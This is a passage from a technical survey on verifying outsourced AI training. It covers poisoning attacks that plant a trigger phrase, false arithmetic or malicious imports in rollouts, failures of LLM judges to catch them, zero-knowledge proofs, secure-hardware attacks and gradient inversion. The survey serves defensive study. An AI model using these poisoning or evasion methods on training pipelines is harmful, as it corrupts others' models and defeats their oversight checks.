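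|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "All hail to the thief" to the reasoning | Horizontal | Almost 100% of answers contained it within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Import a code library that the attacker could control | Horizontal | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| State that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 equals 5 | Vertical | About 90% success | Failed | Failed for about 50 rounds, then the models unlearned it |
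| Make correct answers needlessly long | Vertical | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

The attacker's solutions contained false sums but still reached the correct answer. Honest participants' models that learned these sums often carried the error through to the final answer, and did much worse on problems that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

An attacker has more power in the vertical set-up. If a share p of a group's answers is poisoned and correct, and the rest are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined influence, √(p(1 − p)). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers are poisoned, and is still 0.4 when a fifth are. In the vertical set-up, the attacker writes the whole group, so it can reach the maximum by filling the other half with gibberish. In the horizontal set-up, honest nodes' correct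 answers dilute the effect, and the attack failed when the malicious share was very low.

Withholding the correct answers from workers did not help. The attackers had the model solve each problem several times, took the most common result as correct, and built the poisoned solution around it. Penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour also offered little protection.

The token check misses the false sums because 5 is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also requires all nodes to have the same model, which the judge does not, but the judge takes a lot of compute. It accepted only 1.5% of answers with false sums and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of good honest solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of those with the phrase, often without mentioning the phrase.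 Blagoev and colleagues did not test attacks that use text written to fool the judge.

Neither defence could stop the long answers, because the model had written every word and the reasoning was sound. The attacker asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest answer that earned full marks. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. INTELLECT-2's length penalty would also have made this attack less effective, since a correct answer 2,000 tokens over the requested length earned 0.4 instead of 1. Assigning both the problem and the random seed should work better, because the attacker would have only one valid answer to submit. Blagoev and colleagues say that public seeds and bitwise reproducibility would let another node validate an answer perfectly, but they did not test this.

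Even a perfect check of that kind would show only where the text came from. By round 40, honest models were adding the attacker's phrase to nearly every answer. Those answers were genuine outputs of the current weights, so they would have passed checks using TOPLOC, a shared seed or full re-execution. A correct solution written by a mathematician would fail the same checks, although it might be excellent training material. Determining whether a text is safe to train on requires examining its content, and the judge's errors show that this is still unreliable.

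## Cryptographic proofs that training was done correctly

The checks so far all rely on someone other than the worker, such as a second worker, a validator or a majority of participants, to repeat or compare the work. With a cryptographic proof, the worker instead returns the trained weights with a short file that anyone can use to confirm, often in less than a second, that the weights came from the agreed procedure. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the person checking it learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

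*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined what a proof of training should guarantee. The first practical versions handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Later systems handle neural networks, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

### From a training step to a proof

The worker first fixes everything the result may depend on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the worker publishes three hashes before training starts. One covers the starting weights and another covers the settings, such as the learning rate. The third is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the training examples, each with a note of its source and licence. A public random seed then determines which examples go into each batch. If that choice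 must stay secret, the worker can instead prove that every example came from the tree without revealing which ones it used.

Next, the worker writes each training step as equations over a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wraps around at a prime. With the prime 17, for example, 9 + 12 = 4, because 21 is 4 more than 17. Real systems use primes of up to about 2²⁵⁵. Arithmetic in a field never needs rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Weights are not whole numbers, so the worker multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds once. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 123.

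Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but functions such as exponentials do not. For those, the worker uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used appears in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that equations and table lookups can also cover the backward pass and the weight update in a large language model.

Most of a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier (whoever checks the proof) confirm such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the worker has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives these four numbers as x and y each take the values 0 and 1.

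1. The worker adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, which gives 12. The worker sends g(4, y) = −1 + 14y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, which gives 139. The worker uses its commitment to prove that g(4, 10) really is 139.

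A worker who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 8 + 2x. At x = 4 this gives 16 instead of 12, so the worker would need another false formula in the second round, and the commitment would expose it in the third. The worker avoids detection only if a random choice lands on a point where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so with 2²⁵⁵ numbers to choose from the risk is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In practice the worker derives the random numbers from a hash of the messages so far, so the verifier doesn't need to be online.

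Finally, the worker joins the step proofs. Each one links the hash of the weights before the step to the hash after it, and the next proof has to start from that second hash. To avoid sending thousands of proofs, the worker can produce one proof that it has checked two others, and repeat this until a single proof covers the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that does this. Its final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the dataset.

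### What the verifier learns

An accepted proof shows that some set of examples matches the published root, and that training on those examples with the declared settings turns the committed starting weights into the delivered ones. The verifier does not have to trust the worker or its hardware, but the guarantee depends on the cryptography and on software that translates the training step into the right equations.

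The proof does not show that the data is good. It will still be valid if a worker trains correctly on poisoned examples or enters a false licence in the tree. It also does not show that this was the only run. As with rollouts, the owner has to assign the random seed so that the worker cannot try several and pick one.

The proof also covers an approximate version of training. Akgül and colleagues allow each value a small tolerance, because the fixed-point numbers and tables do not match ordinary arithmetic exactly. As in TAO, errors within the tolerance might add up over many steps. The approximations also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

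A zero-knowledge proof hides the training data and weights from the verifier, but not from the worker, who needs them to compute the proof. It therefore gives no secrecy to an owner who supplied both to the worker. It is useful if the owner later wants to show a customer or regulator how the model was trained without handing over the data.

### What proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs take so long. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so the parts of a GPU that make AI fast sit mostly idle. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

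The table gives proving times for three systems, scaled to a run of 10,000 steps. VeriLoRA (formerly zkLoRA) and Verifiable Fine-Tuning train only an adapter and leave the main model unchanged.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Proving time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, 16 images per step | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
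| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on one A100 GPU | 29 days |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model of unreported size, 2,048-token sequences | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four GPUs | 1.9 to 3.6 days |

The third system looks fastest, but it used several GPUs and may have trained a smaller model. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported.

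According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as to compute it. A run that takes about 42 minutes on one GPU would need 29 days of proving. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training costs about $1.40 and the proofs about $1,400. Some owners might pay that for a small but important job. If the weights from every step are saved, 100 GPUs could prove different steps at the same time and finish in about seven hours for the same total price. These figures leave out the work of combining the step proofs.

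The multiple would be worse for pretraining. VeriLoRA took up to 554 seconds to commit to the main model's weights, but only had to do this once because those weights never changed. In pretraining, every weight changes at every step, so the worker would have to commit to all of them again each time.

Proofs that a model was run correctly have improved quickly. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, took about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, while the commercial system Attestable takes 0.019 seconds per token for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, on a newer GPU. Training benefits less from these advances because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, a training run is long, often involves random choices, and carries its state from one step to the next.

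An owner who can find two workers, at least one of them honest, can use refereed delegation, which takes much less computation than a proof. In Verde's best case, it took about 3.3 times the plain computation. A proof makes more sense when the owner has only one worker available or must convince outsiders who would not trust either the workers or the referee.

### Proving the result instead of the run

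For some simple models, the worker can prove that the final weights are close to the best possible ones without proving how it found them. At the best weights, the gradient is zero. For example, if a model has one weight and a loss of (w − 3)², its gradient is 2(w − 3). If the worker proves that the gradient at the delivered weight is 0.02, that weight must be 0.01 away from the best value, 3.

The same reasoning works for any loss shaped like a single bowl. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction, the distance from the weights to the optimum is at most the size of the gradient divided by m. The worker then has to prove one gradient calculation over the whole dataset instead of thousands of training steps. The proof can leave out those steps because, for such a loss, every correct method ends up at the same weights.

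Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a loss of this shape, but neural networks do not. Their loss has many points where the gradient is close to zero, and some of those points are poor models. Developers also usually stop training a large language model before it reaches such a point. So for neural networks, a small gradient is weak evidence that the worker followed the agreed procedure.

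In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the trainer prove a test score instead. An auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss on medical text, and the range of acceptable scores. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the finished weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The trainer then runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score.

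This requires a proof of one forward pass, however long the training run was. For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on made-up numbers to get these times, so a complete proof may take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 2 to 3.5 minutes for the smaller models, but the trainer can reuse the commitment in later tests.

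A good score does not show how the trainer produced the model, because very different training runs can produce the same score. The trainer may have skipped some of the agreed data, added undeclared data, or started from somebody else's model. The test would also miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include its trigger. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of a model's origin or general safety.

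An owner who gets the weights back can run the same test without any proof. zkLLMPoT is more useful to outsiders, such as a regulator who wants to test a company's model but is not allowed to see the weights.

### Proving random parts of a large run

Another way to save work is to record the whole computation but prove only random parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that are already trained. The worker commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but a false value can go undetected. The researchers recommend the method for settings where a cheating worker would face many checks or lose money if caught.

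In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a related design for pretraining the largest models, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They have governments in mind. An auditor wants to check what a developer is doing in its own data centre, and the developer does not want to reveal the model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a full description of a training step. The auditor picks random examples, and the developer proves one complete step on them.
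2. The developer trains deterministically, so that it can later repeat any step bit for bit.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
4. A device owned by the auditor records and hashes the traffic between machines. Without it, the developer could make up consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
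5. After the run, the auditor signs the end of the chain and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed selects which steps, layers and values to check.
6. The developer repeats the selected computations and proves that the chosen values match the hashes and follow from one another.

The proof covers the GPUs' actual arithmetic, including the rounding, not a fixed-point version. This rules out sumcheck, which needs exact arithmetic, so the proof recomputes randomly chosen entries of each matrix. If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing all of them.

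Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured only part of the cost:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training of Llama 7B on eight H100 GPUs | 1.6% slower with 2,048-token sequences, 8.2% slower with 8,192 | Measured |
| Hashing during training | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate that assumes optimised software |
| Total burden on a 405-billion-parameter run | About 2 to 10% | Estimate |
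| Proofs of the selected samples | About 0.33% of a $100 million training budget | Estimate |
| Time to a prototype ready for deployment | About 36 months | Estimate |

The largest runs often split each layer among the GPUs in one machine. In the researchers' tests, making the communication between those GPUs deterministic reduced its bandwidth by at least 64%. They hope to solve this with custom software. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The researchers call this the riskiest part of the plan and say they would have to redesign the plan if it failed.

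### Why the estimate fell from 500,000-fold to 10%

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times the training itself. The figures differ mainly because the two approaches prove different amounts of the run.

The researchers estimate that proving one full step would cost about $14,000, even though the proof only samples the entries within that step. In a run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million, each step costs $1,000, so proving every step would cost 14 times as much as the training. They calculate that checking every entry would multiply that by roughly another 100,000, bringing the total to more than a million times the cost of training. An owner who wants the whole run proved is therefore no better off than Baker and colleagues thought.

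Like spot checks in volunteer computing, sampling is likely to miss false steps when they are rare. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing them all is about 0.004%. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the auditor will miss it 99% of the time. The 0.33% budget pays for only ten full-step proofs, along with thousands of narrower checks. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

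The design is better suited to enforcing a limit on total computation, its first intended use, than to protecting an owner against a backdoor, which may take only one altered step. A developer who secretly trains a larger model or runs extra steps leaves evidence throughout the run, either in the shape of the hashed weights or in the amount of network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking for this would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

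### Using the network device with volunteers

In a data centre, the auditor can install the device on the cables between machines and seal it. A device in a volunteer's home would not have that protection, and one per volunteer would be expensive. The owner may not need devices in homes, because the traffic in many open runs already passes through machines that the owner or coordinator controls. The coordinator of a run like Covenant-72B could hash the updates as they arrive in storage, and relays like those in Pluralis-8B could hash every activation and gradient.

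These hashes would show what each participant sent but not how they produced it. In the pipeline run, the relays had access to the signals going into and out of every stage, so a later proof could connect the two. In Covenant-72B, a participant sent one compressed update after 30 local steps and did everything in between on its own GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their device cannot monitor traffic inside a machine. They also list training across several sites, where different parties control the network, as an unsolved problem.

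Volunteers would have trouble with the rest of the procedure too. Each type of GPU needs its own version of the proof software to match its rounding. Participants also have to keep or be able to recreate old weights to answer the auditor's questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, 100 steps of weights take up 1.6 terabytes. If a participant cannot produce a requested value, the auditor must reject the work and may not pick another sample, since a cheat could otherwise withhold any incriminating value. An honest volunteer who had left the run would also fail the check.

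The proposal includes a weaker version in which a network card replaces the auditor's device, hashing the traffic and signing the result. Nobody would have to visit the volunteer's home, but the volunteer would need a data-centre network card, and the owner would have to trust the card's manufacturer.

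## Relying on secure hardware

An owner who is willing to trust chip makers can use secure hardware instead of repeating a worker's computation or asking for a cryptographic proof of it. A chip with a trusted execution environment hides a program and its data from the machine's operator and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. If both features work as intended, the owner gets a correct result and keeps the data and weights secret.

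### How the hardware isolates a job

A server's operator can normally read everything in its memory. The operator controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines, and can use it to copy a customer's data during a job. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are server processor features that run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the memory of this machine with a key that the operator never receives, so an operator who reads the memory gets only encrypted data.

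A GPU needs unencrypted data to calculate with, so it needs its own protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how Nvidia's protection works on the H100, a data-centre GPU. The GPU holds the job in a protected region of its memory, and a hardware firewall keeps the operator's software out. Someone could tap the connection between the processor and the GPU, so the sender encrypts the data and the receiver checks that nobody has altered it.

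### One job from start to finish

Suppose an owner wants to fine-tune a model on patients' records, using a stranger's server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe the GPU's part in detail, as do Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from Nvidia. The job goes through these steps:

1. The owner encrypts the records and the starting weights and sends them to the worker, but keeps the decryption key. The owner also works out which hashes the approved software should produce when it loads.
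2. The worker switches the GPUs to confidential mode and restarts them. In this mode they run only firmware (the chip's built-in software) that Nvidia has signed.
3. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and records hashes of the software it loads, called measurements. If the owner has set the virtual machine up to measure the training program too, changing a single line of that program changes the measurements.
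4. The virtual machine and each GPU agree on secret keys for the connection between them.
5. Each GPU signs a report of its own measurements. The signing key derives from a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory. Software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked them, and that the measurements match Nvidia's published values.
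6. The processor signs its measurements with a key that leads back to Intel, and the owner compares them with the expected ones.
7. If everything matches, the owner sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The virtual machine decrypts the records and weights, and training begins.
8. At the end, the virtual machine encrypts the trained weights for the owner, and the GPUs erase their keys and memory.

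A worker who altered the program to skip steps or plant a backdoor would fail at step 6 and never receive the key.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is free of bugs or that the data is good. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

Some information still leaks. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted but most of the labels around them were not, so an operator could tell which operations were running. The time a transfer took could also reveal its size. They could not assess one of the main data paths because Nvidia does not publish its code.

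### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. With it on, training in 16-bit arithmetic took 11 to 13% longer. The calculations ran at full speed, and the entire slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs.

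| Work | Hardware | Extra time or lost speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its weights for each token | Eight B200s | 11% |
| Generating text, software adapted to confidential mode | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Generating text, standard software | One B200 | 35 to 39% |
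| Generating text | One H100 | 21 to 30% |

The H100 figures, from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), measure how much longer users waited for an answer. They come from different models and software, so the chips themselves may explain little of the gap. On a single B200, software alone accounted for the difference between a 1% slowdown and one of nearly 40%. Every command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and standard software also makes the GPU wait while results travel back to the processor. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, each step took 1.04 times as long.

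Asad and Grunseid did not measure training on one GPU. A fine-tuning job that fits on a single GPU has no GPU-to-GPU traffic to encrypt, so with suitable software it should lose less than the 11 to 13% above. It would slow down if it had to keep fetching weights from the processor's memory, because the encrypted connection carries only about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, loading a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format takes about 14 seconds. That delay is negligible if it happens once, but repeating it at every step would make training far too slow.

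In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much larger slowdowns with an older approach. They studied GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and average their gradients after every step. They emulated the encryption for several GPUs and checked the emulation against one real H100. With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL.

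The gradients travel around a ring of GPUs, which encrypt and decrypt them at each stage. With n GPUs there are 2(n − 1) stages, so four GPUs need 6 and eight need 14. Training software normally sends gradients in many small batches so that the GPUs can keep calculating during the transfer, but every batch adds its own encryption overhead. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. Asad and Grunseid's results are the better guide for current hardware, because they measured real B200s and found that encryption slowed their connections by only 10 to 18%.

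Neither study covers transfers between machines, which also slow down in confidential mode because data cannot go straight from the network card to the GPU. This would hardly matter in a run like Covenant-72B, where participants already spent 70 seconds per round exchanging updates. Moving a 2-gigabyte update out of a GPU at 10 gigabytes per second takes 0.2 seconds. Even the 24% overhead of 8-bit training is far below that of refereed delegation.

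### Which machines have it

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations of GPU: Hopper, which includes the H100, Blackwell, which includes the B200, and Rubin. Lee and colleagues also name the RTX Pro 6000, a professional Blackwell card. The generation matters for large jobs because an eight-GPU Hopper server can run as one confidential machine, but the traffic between its GPUs stays unencrypted. According to Super Protocol (2026), which sells confidential computing, Hopper servers can therefore protect either one GPU or the whole machine, while Blackwell servers can protect groups of one, two, four or eight.

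Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards are not on these lists, and a card with the feature would still need a suitable processor beside it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel requires at least eight memory modules before TDX will run, whereas home computers usually have two or four slots. Volunteers with gaming PCs therefore cannot offer a confidential GPU. An owner can still give them work that is not secret and check it by other means, but hiding data from them would require cryptographic methods that need no special chip. A network that required attestation would exclude most of the people volunteer computing was meant for.

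### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory modules.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory under Intel's SGX; attestation under AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation under SGX |
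| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Attestation under SGX and TDX; secret keys inside SEV-SNP virtual machines |

SGX is an older Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Its weaknesses matter for TDX because both rely on the same Intel-certified component for attestation.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel adopted the weaker method to protect up to a terabyte.

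TEE.fail recovered the key that certifies a processor's attestations from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. The attack required physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a machine's owner has. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation for any software. The paper also demonstrated an attack that presents a genuine GPU attestation from another computer while running the work with no protection. In the fine-tuning example, the owner of the encrypted data would see two valid attestations at steps 5 and 6 and send the decryption key to an ordinary machine. The worker could then read the records, copy the weights and return any result it chose.

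The Battering RAM device changes memory traffic instead of only watching it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device behaves normally while the server starts, passes all the checks, and only then begins redirecting protected data. KU Leuven, where some of the device's inventors work, says the attack bypassed the strongest defences then in use.

The chip makers did not promise repairs:

- Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and that it had said so in 2021. It pointed to an optional mode on newer Xeon processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can fix the encryption in existing processors.
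- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.
- Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

Nvidia's position is the least clear. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on memory connections as a goal, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". An attack that uses a hobbyist's device costing less than $1,000 is difficult to describe as sophisticated.

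Researchers have since found attacks that need no physical access. Fabricked, published in 2026, lets a malicious operator read and change the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines and forge their attestations, according to Tom's Hardware. It worked every time in the researchers' tests. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper in which an operator inferred secrets from the pattern of a TDX virtual machine's memory use. Intel says programmers can prevent this by writing software whose memory use does not depend on secret data. Splitting text into tokens normally involves looking up pieces of that text, so a cautious owner might do it before sending the data out.

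### When the worker owns the machine

A cloud customer relies on guards, locked doors and cameras to keep an interposer away from the server. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers consider rogue employees, technicians, police and tampering during shipping to be realistic threats, so a guarded building is not a complete defence. But an employee who attaches a device to a running server risks being seen, while a worker who owns the machine can attach one at home, take as long as necessary, and try again after a mistake.

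The attestation does not show the owner which of these situations applies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses the technology, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on a suitable server in a basement. The resulting TDX attestation looks the same as one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's cloud adds a signature showing that the virtual machine runs there, but the customer then has to rely on more of Microsoft's own software.

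In an open network, an attacker can also use one stolen key to sign attestations for machines that do not exist, allowing a Sybil attack in which every fake worker appears to have secure hardware. Intel's attestations include an identifier for the processor, so a coordinator could accept only one worker per identifier, but the attacker would still have one trusted worker for each stolen key.

Chuang and colleagues report that networks have begun to require evidence that a machine is in a secure cloud building, or to accept only particular processors in known locations. The Ritual essay describes a planned Intel feature that would let a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a given processor. These measures bring back a whitelist, though of buildings or companies rather than workers. A participant who rents a confidential server from a cloud company could still join anonymously,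 because a tenant has no physical access to the memory modules. Participants who own their machines, as volunteers do, would have to persuade someone to certify them.

### Who is trusted instead of the operator

| Party | What the owner relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | Chips without exploitable flaws, and signing keys that stay secret |
| Authors of the firmware | Code with no backdoor or serious bug |
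| Attestation services | Correct lists of revoked certificates and approved measurements |
| Whoever guards the building | Keeping everyone away from the hardware, including staff |

The owner must trust both the maker of the processor and the maker of the GPU. The processor protects the confidential virtual machine, which controls the GPU and holds the data before the GPU does, so a flaw in the processor's protection defeats the GPU's protection too.

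The firmware is hard for outsiders to check. Most of Nvidia's is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of its design from patents and intercepted messages. Google signs its firmware, which shows that it meant to release that file, but it does not publish the source code. An owner can therefore confirm that the approved firmware is running but cannot find out everything it does.

Separate services normally check processor and GPU attestations. Intel and Nvidia have a combined service, which is simpler for the owner but makes the owner depend more on a single service. If a service wrongly approved a measurement or failed to list a stolen key, every owner who relied on it would make the same mistake.

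In practice, customers often still have to trust the cloud company not to carry out attacks that the hardware is supposed to stop. *T-time attack analysis* (2025), by a developer of products that use TDX, concluded that an attack requiring control of the host did not directly affect those products, because the developer trusted its cloud providers not to carry it out. The Ritual essay adds that a government can compel a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. It also speculates that a government could demand processor keys from the chip maker.

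Running the job with two cloud companies would let the owner compare their results, but a failure at either one would be enough to expose the patients' records.

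## Keeping data and model weights from the machines that process them

A worker that can read data or weights to compute with them can also copy them, and checking its results won't reveal the copying. Secure hardware is usually the cheapest way to prevent this, but an owner who can't rely on it has to find another way to keep readable data from the workers.

### Reconstructing training data from gradients

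One approach, federated learning, leaves the data where it is and shares gradients computed from it. But an attacker can often reconstruct the data from the gradients, using a technique called gradient inversion.

The basic method, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes it, requires the model's weights and the observed gradient. The attacker makes up a random batch, computes its gradient, and adjusts the batch until its gradient matches the observed one. This worked first on images because pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts. For text, the attacker adjusts the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model) and then replaces each one with the closest real token. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), researchers first applied the image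 method directly to BERT, an early language model, and recovered part of its training text. Later attacks used a second language model to steer the search towards plausible sentences.

Recent attacks take a shortcut by checking which tokens' vectors fit the gradient. A layer multiplies each token's vector x by a weight matrix, and the gradient for that matrix is the product of x and the error signal g that comes back from later layers. If x = (2, 1, 3) and g = (0.5, −1), the gradient has the columns (1, 0.5, 1.5) and (−2, −1, −3). Both are multiples of x, so the attacker can look for a token whose vector is a multiple of them. With several tokens in the batch, each column is a mixture of their vectors, and a token fits if its vector is a mixture of the columns. In a model whose vectors have 2,048 entries, the mixtures of 100 tokens fill only 100 of the 2,048 dimensions, so a token that was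 not in the batch will almost never fit. Once the batch has 2,048 tokens or more, the mixtures can fill the whole space, and then every token fits and the shortcut stops working.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) used this shortcut on Gemma-3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows how much the recovered tokens overlapped with the originals for texts of 16 tokens. The noise is random error added to every number in the gradient as a defence.

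| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 71% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 42% | 28% |
| 8 | 92% | 28% | 19% |

Storing the gradients in a 16-bit format hardly helped, reducing the overlap for four texts from 99% to about 95%. Stronger noise might help. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned the model with noisy gradients, its quiz accuracy held up until the noise exceeded 0.01, but they did not test the attack with noise above 0.001.

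The attack works only if the attacker knows the current weights and the number and length of the texts, and sees a single participant's gradient. The batch must also contain fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, and the vectors have at most a few thousand entries.

Larger batches give only partial protection. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) attacked a 6-billion-parameter model's gradients, averaged over a batch of 16 film reviews. Their reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, compared with 32 for an earlier attack. With 128 reviews, the attack still recovered some meaningful text. Training locally for longer before sending an update did not help in tests on GPT-2, where the overlap was still about 95% after ten passes through the data. Adding strong noise stopped the attack.

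Nobody has shown that these attacks work on updates as heavily compressed as those in Covenant-72B, and that run used mostly public text, so there was little to steal. The danger is much greater for an owner who fine-tunes a model on small batches of private records.

### What each method hides

The available methods keep different things secret, and most leave at least one machine that can read the data.

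| Method | What it hides | From whom | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or cleaned data | Whatever the owner leaves out | Everyone | Every worker can read the rest |
| Differential privacy | Most of the influence of any one person's data | Anyone who sees the noisy updates or the finished model | The machine that computes the gradients |
| Secure aggregation | Each participant's update | The coordinator and other participants | Each participant's own machine |
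| Secure multiparty computation | The data and all intermediate values | Each worker, unless they collude | The owner |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data and all intermediate values | The worker | Whoever holds the key |

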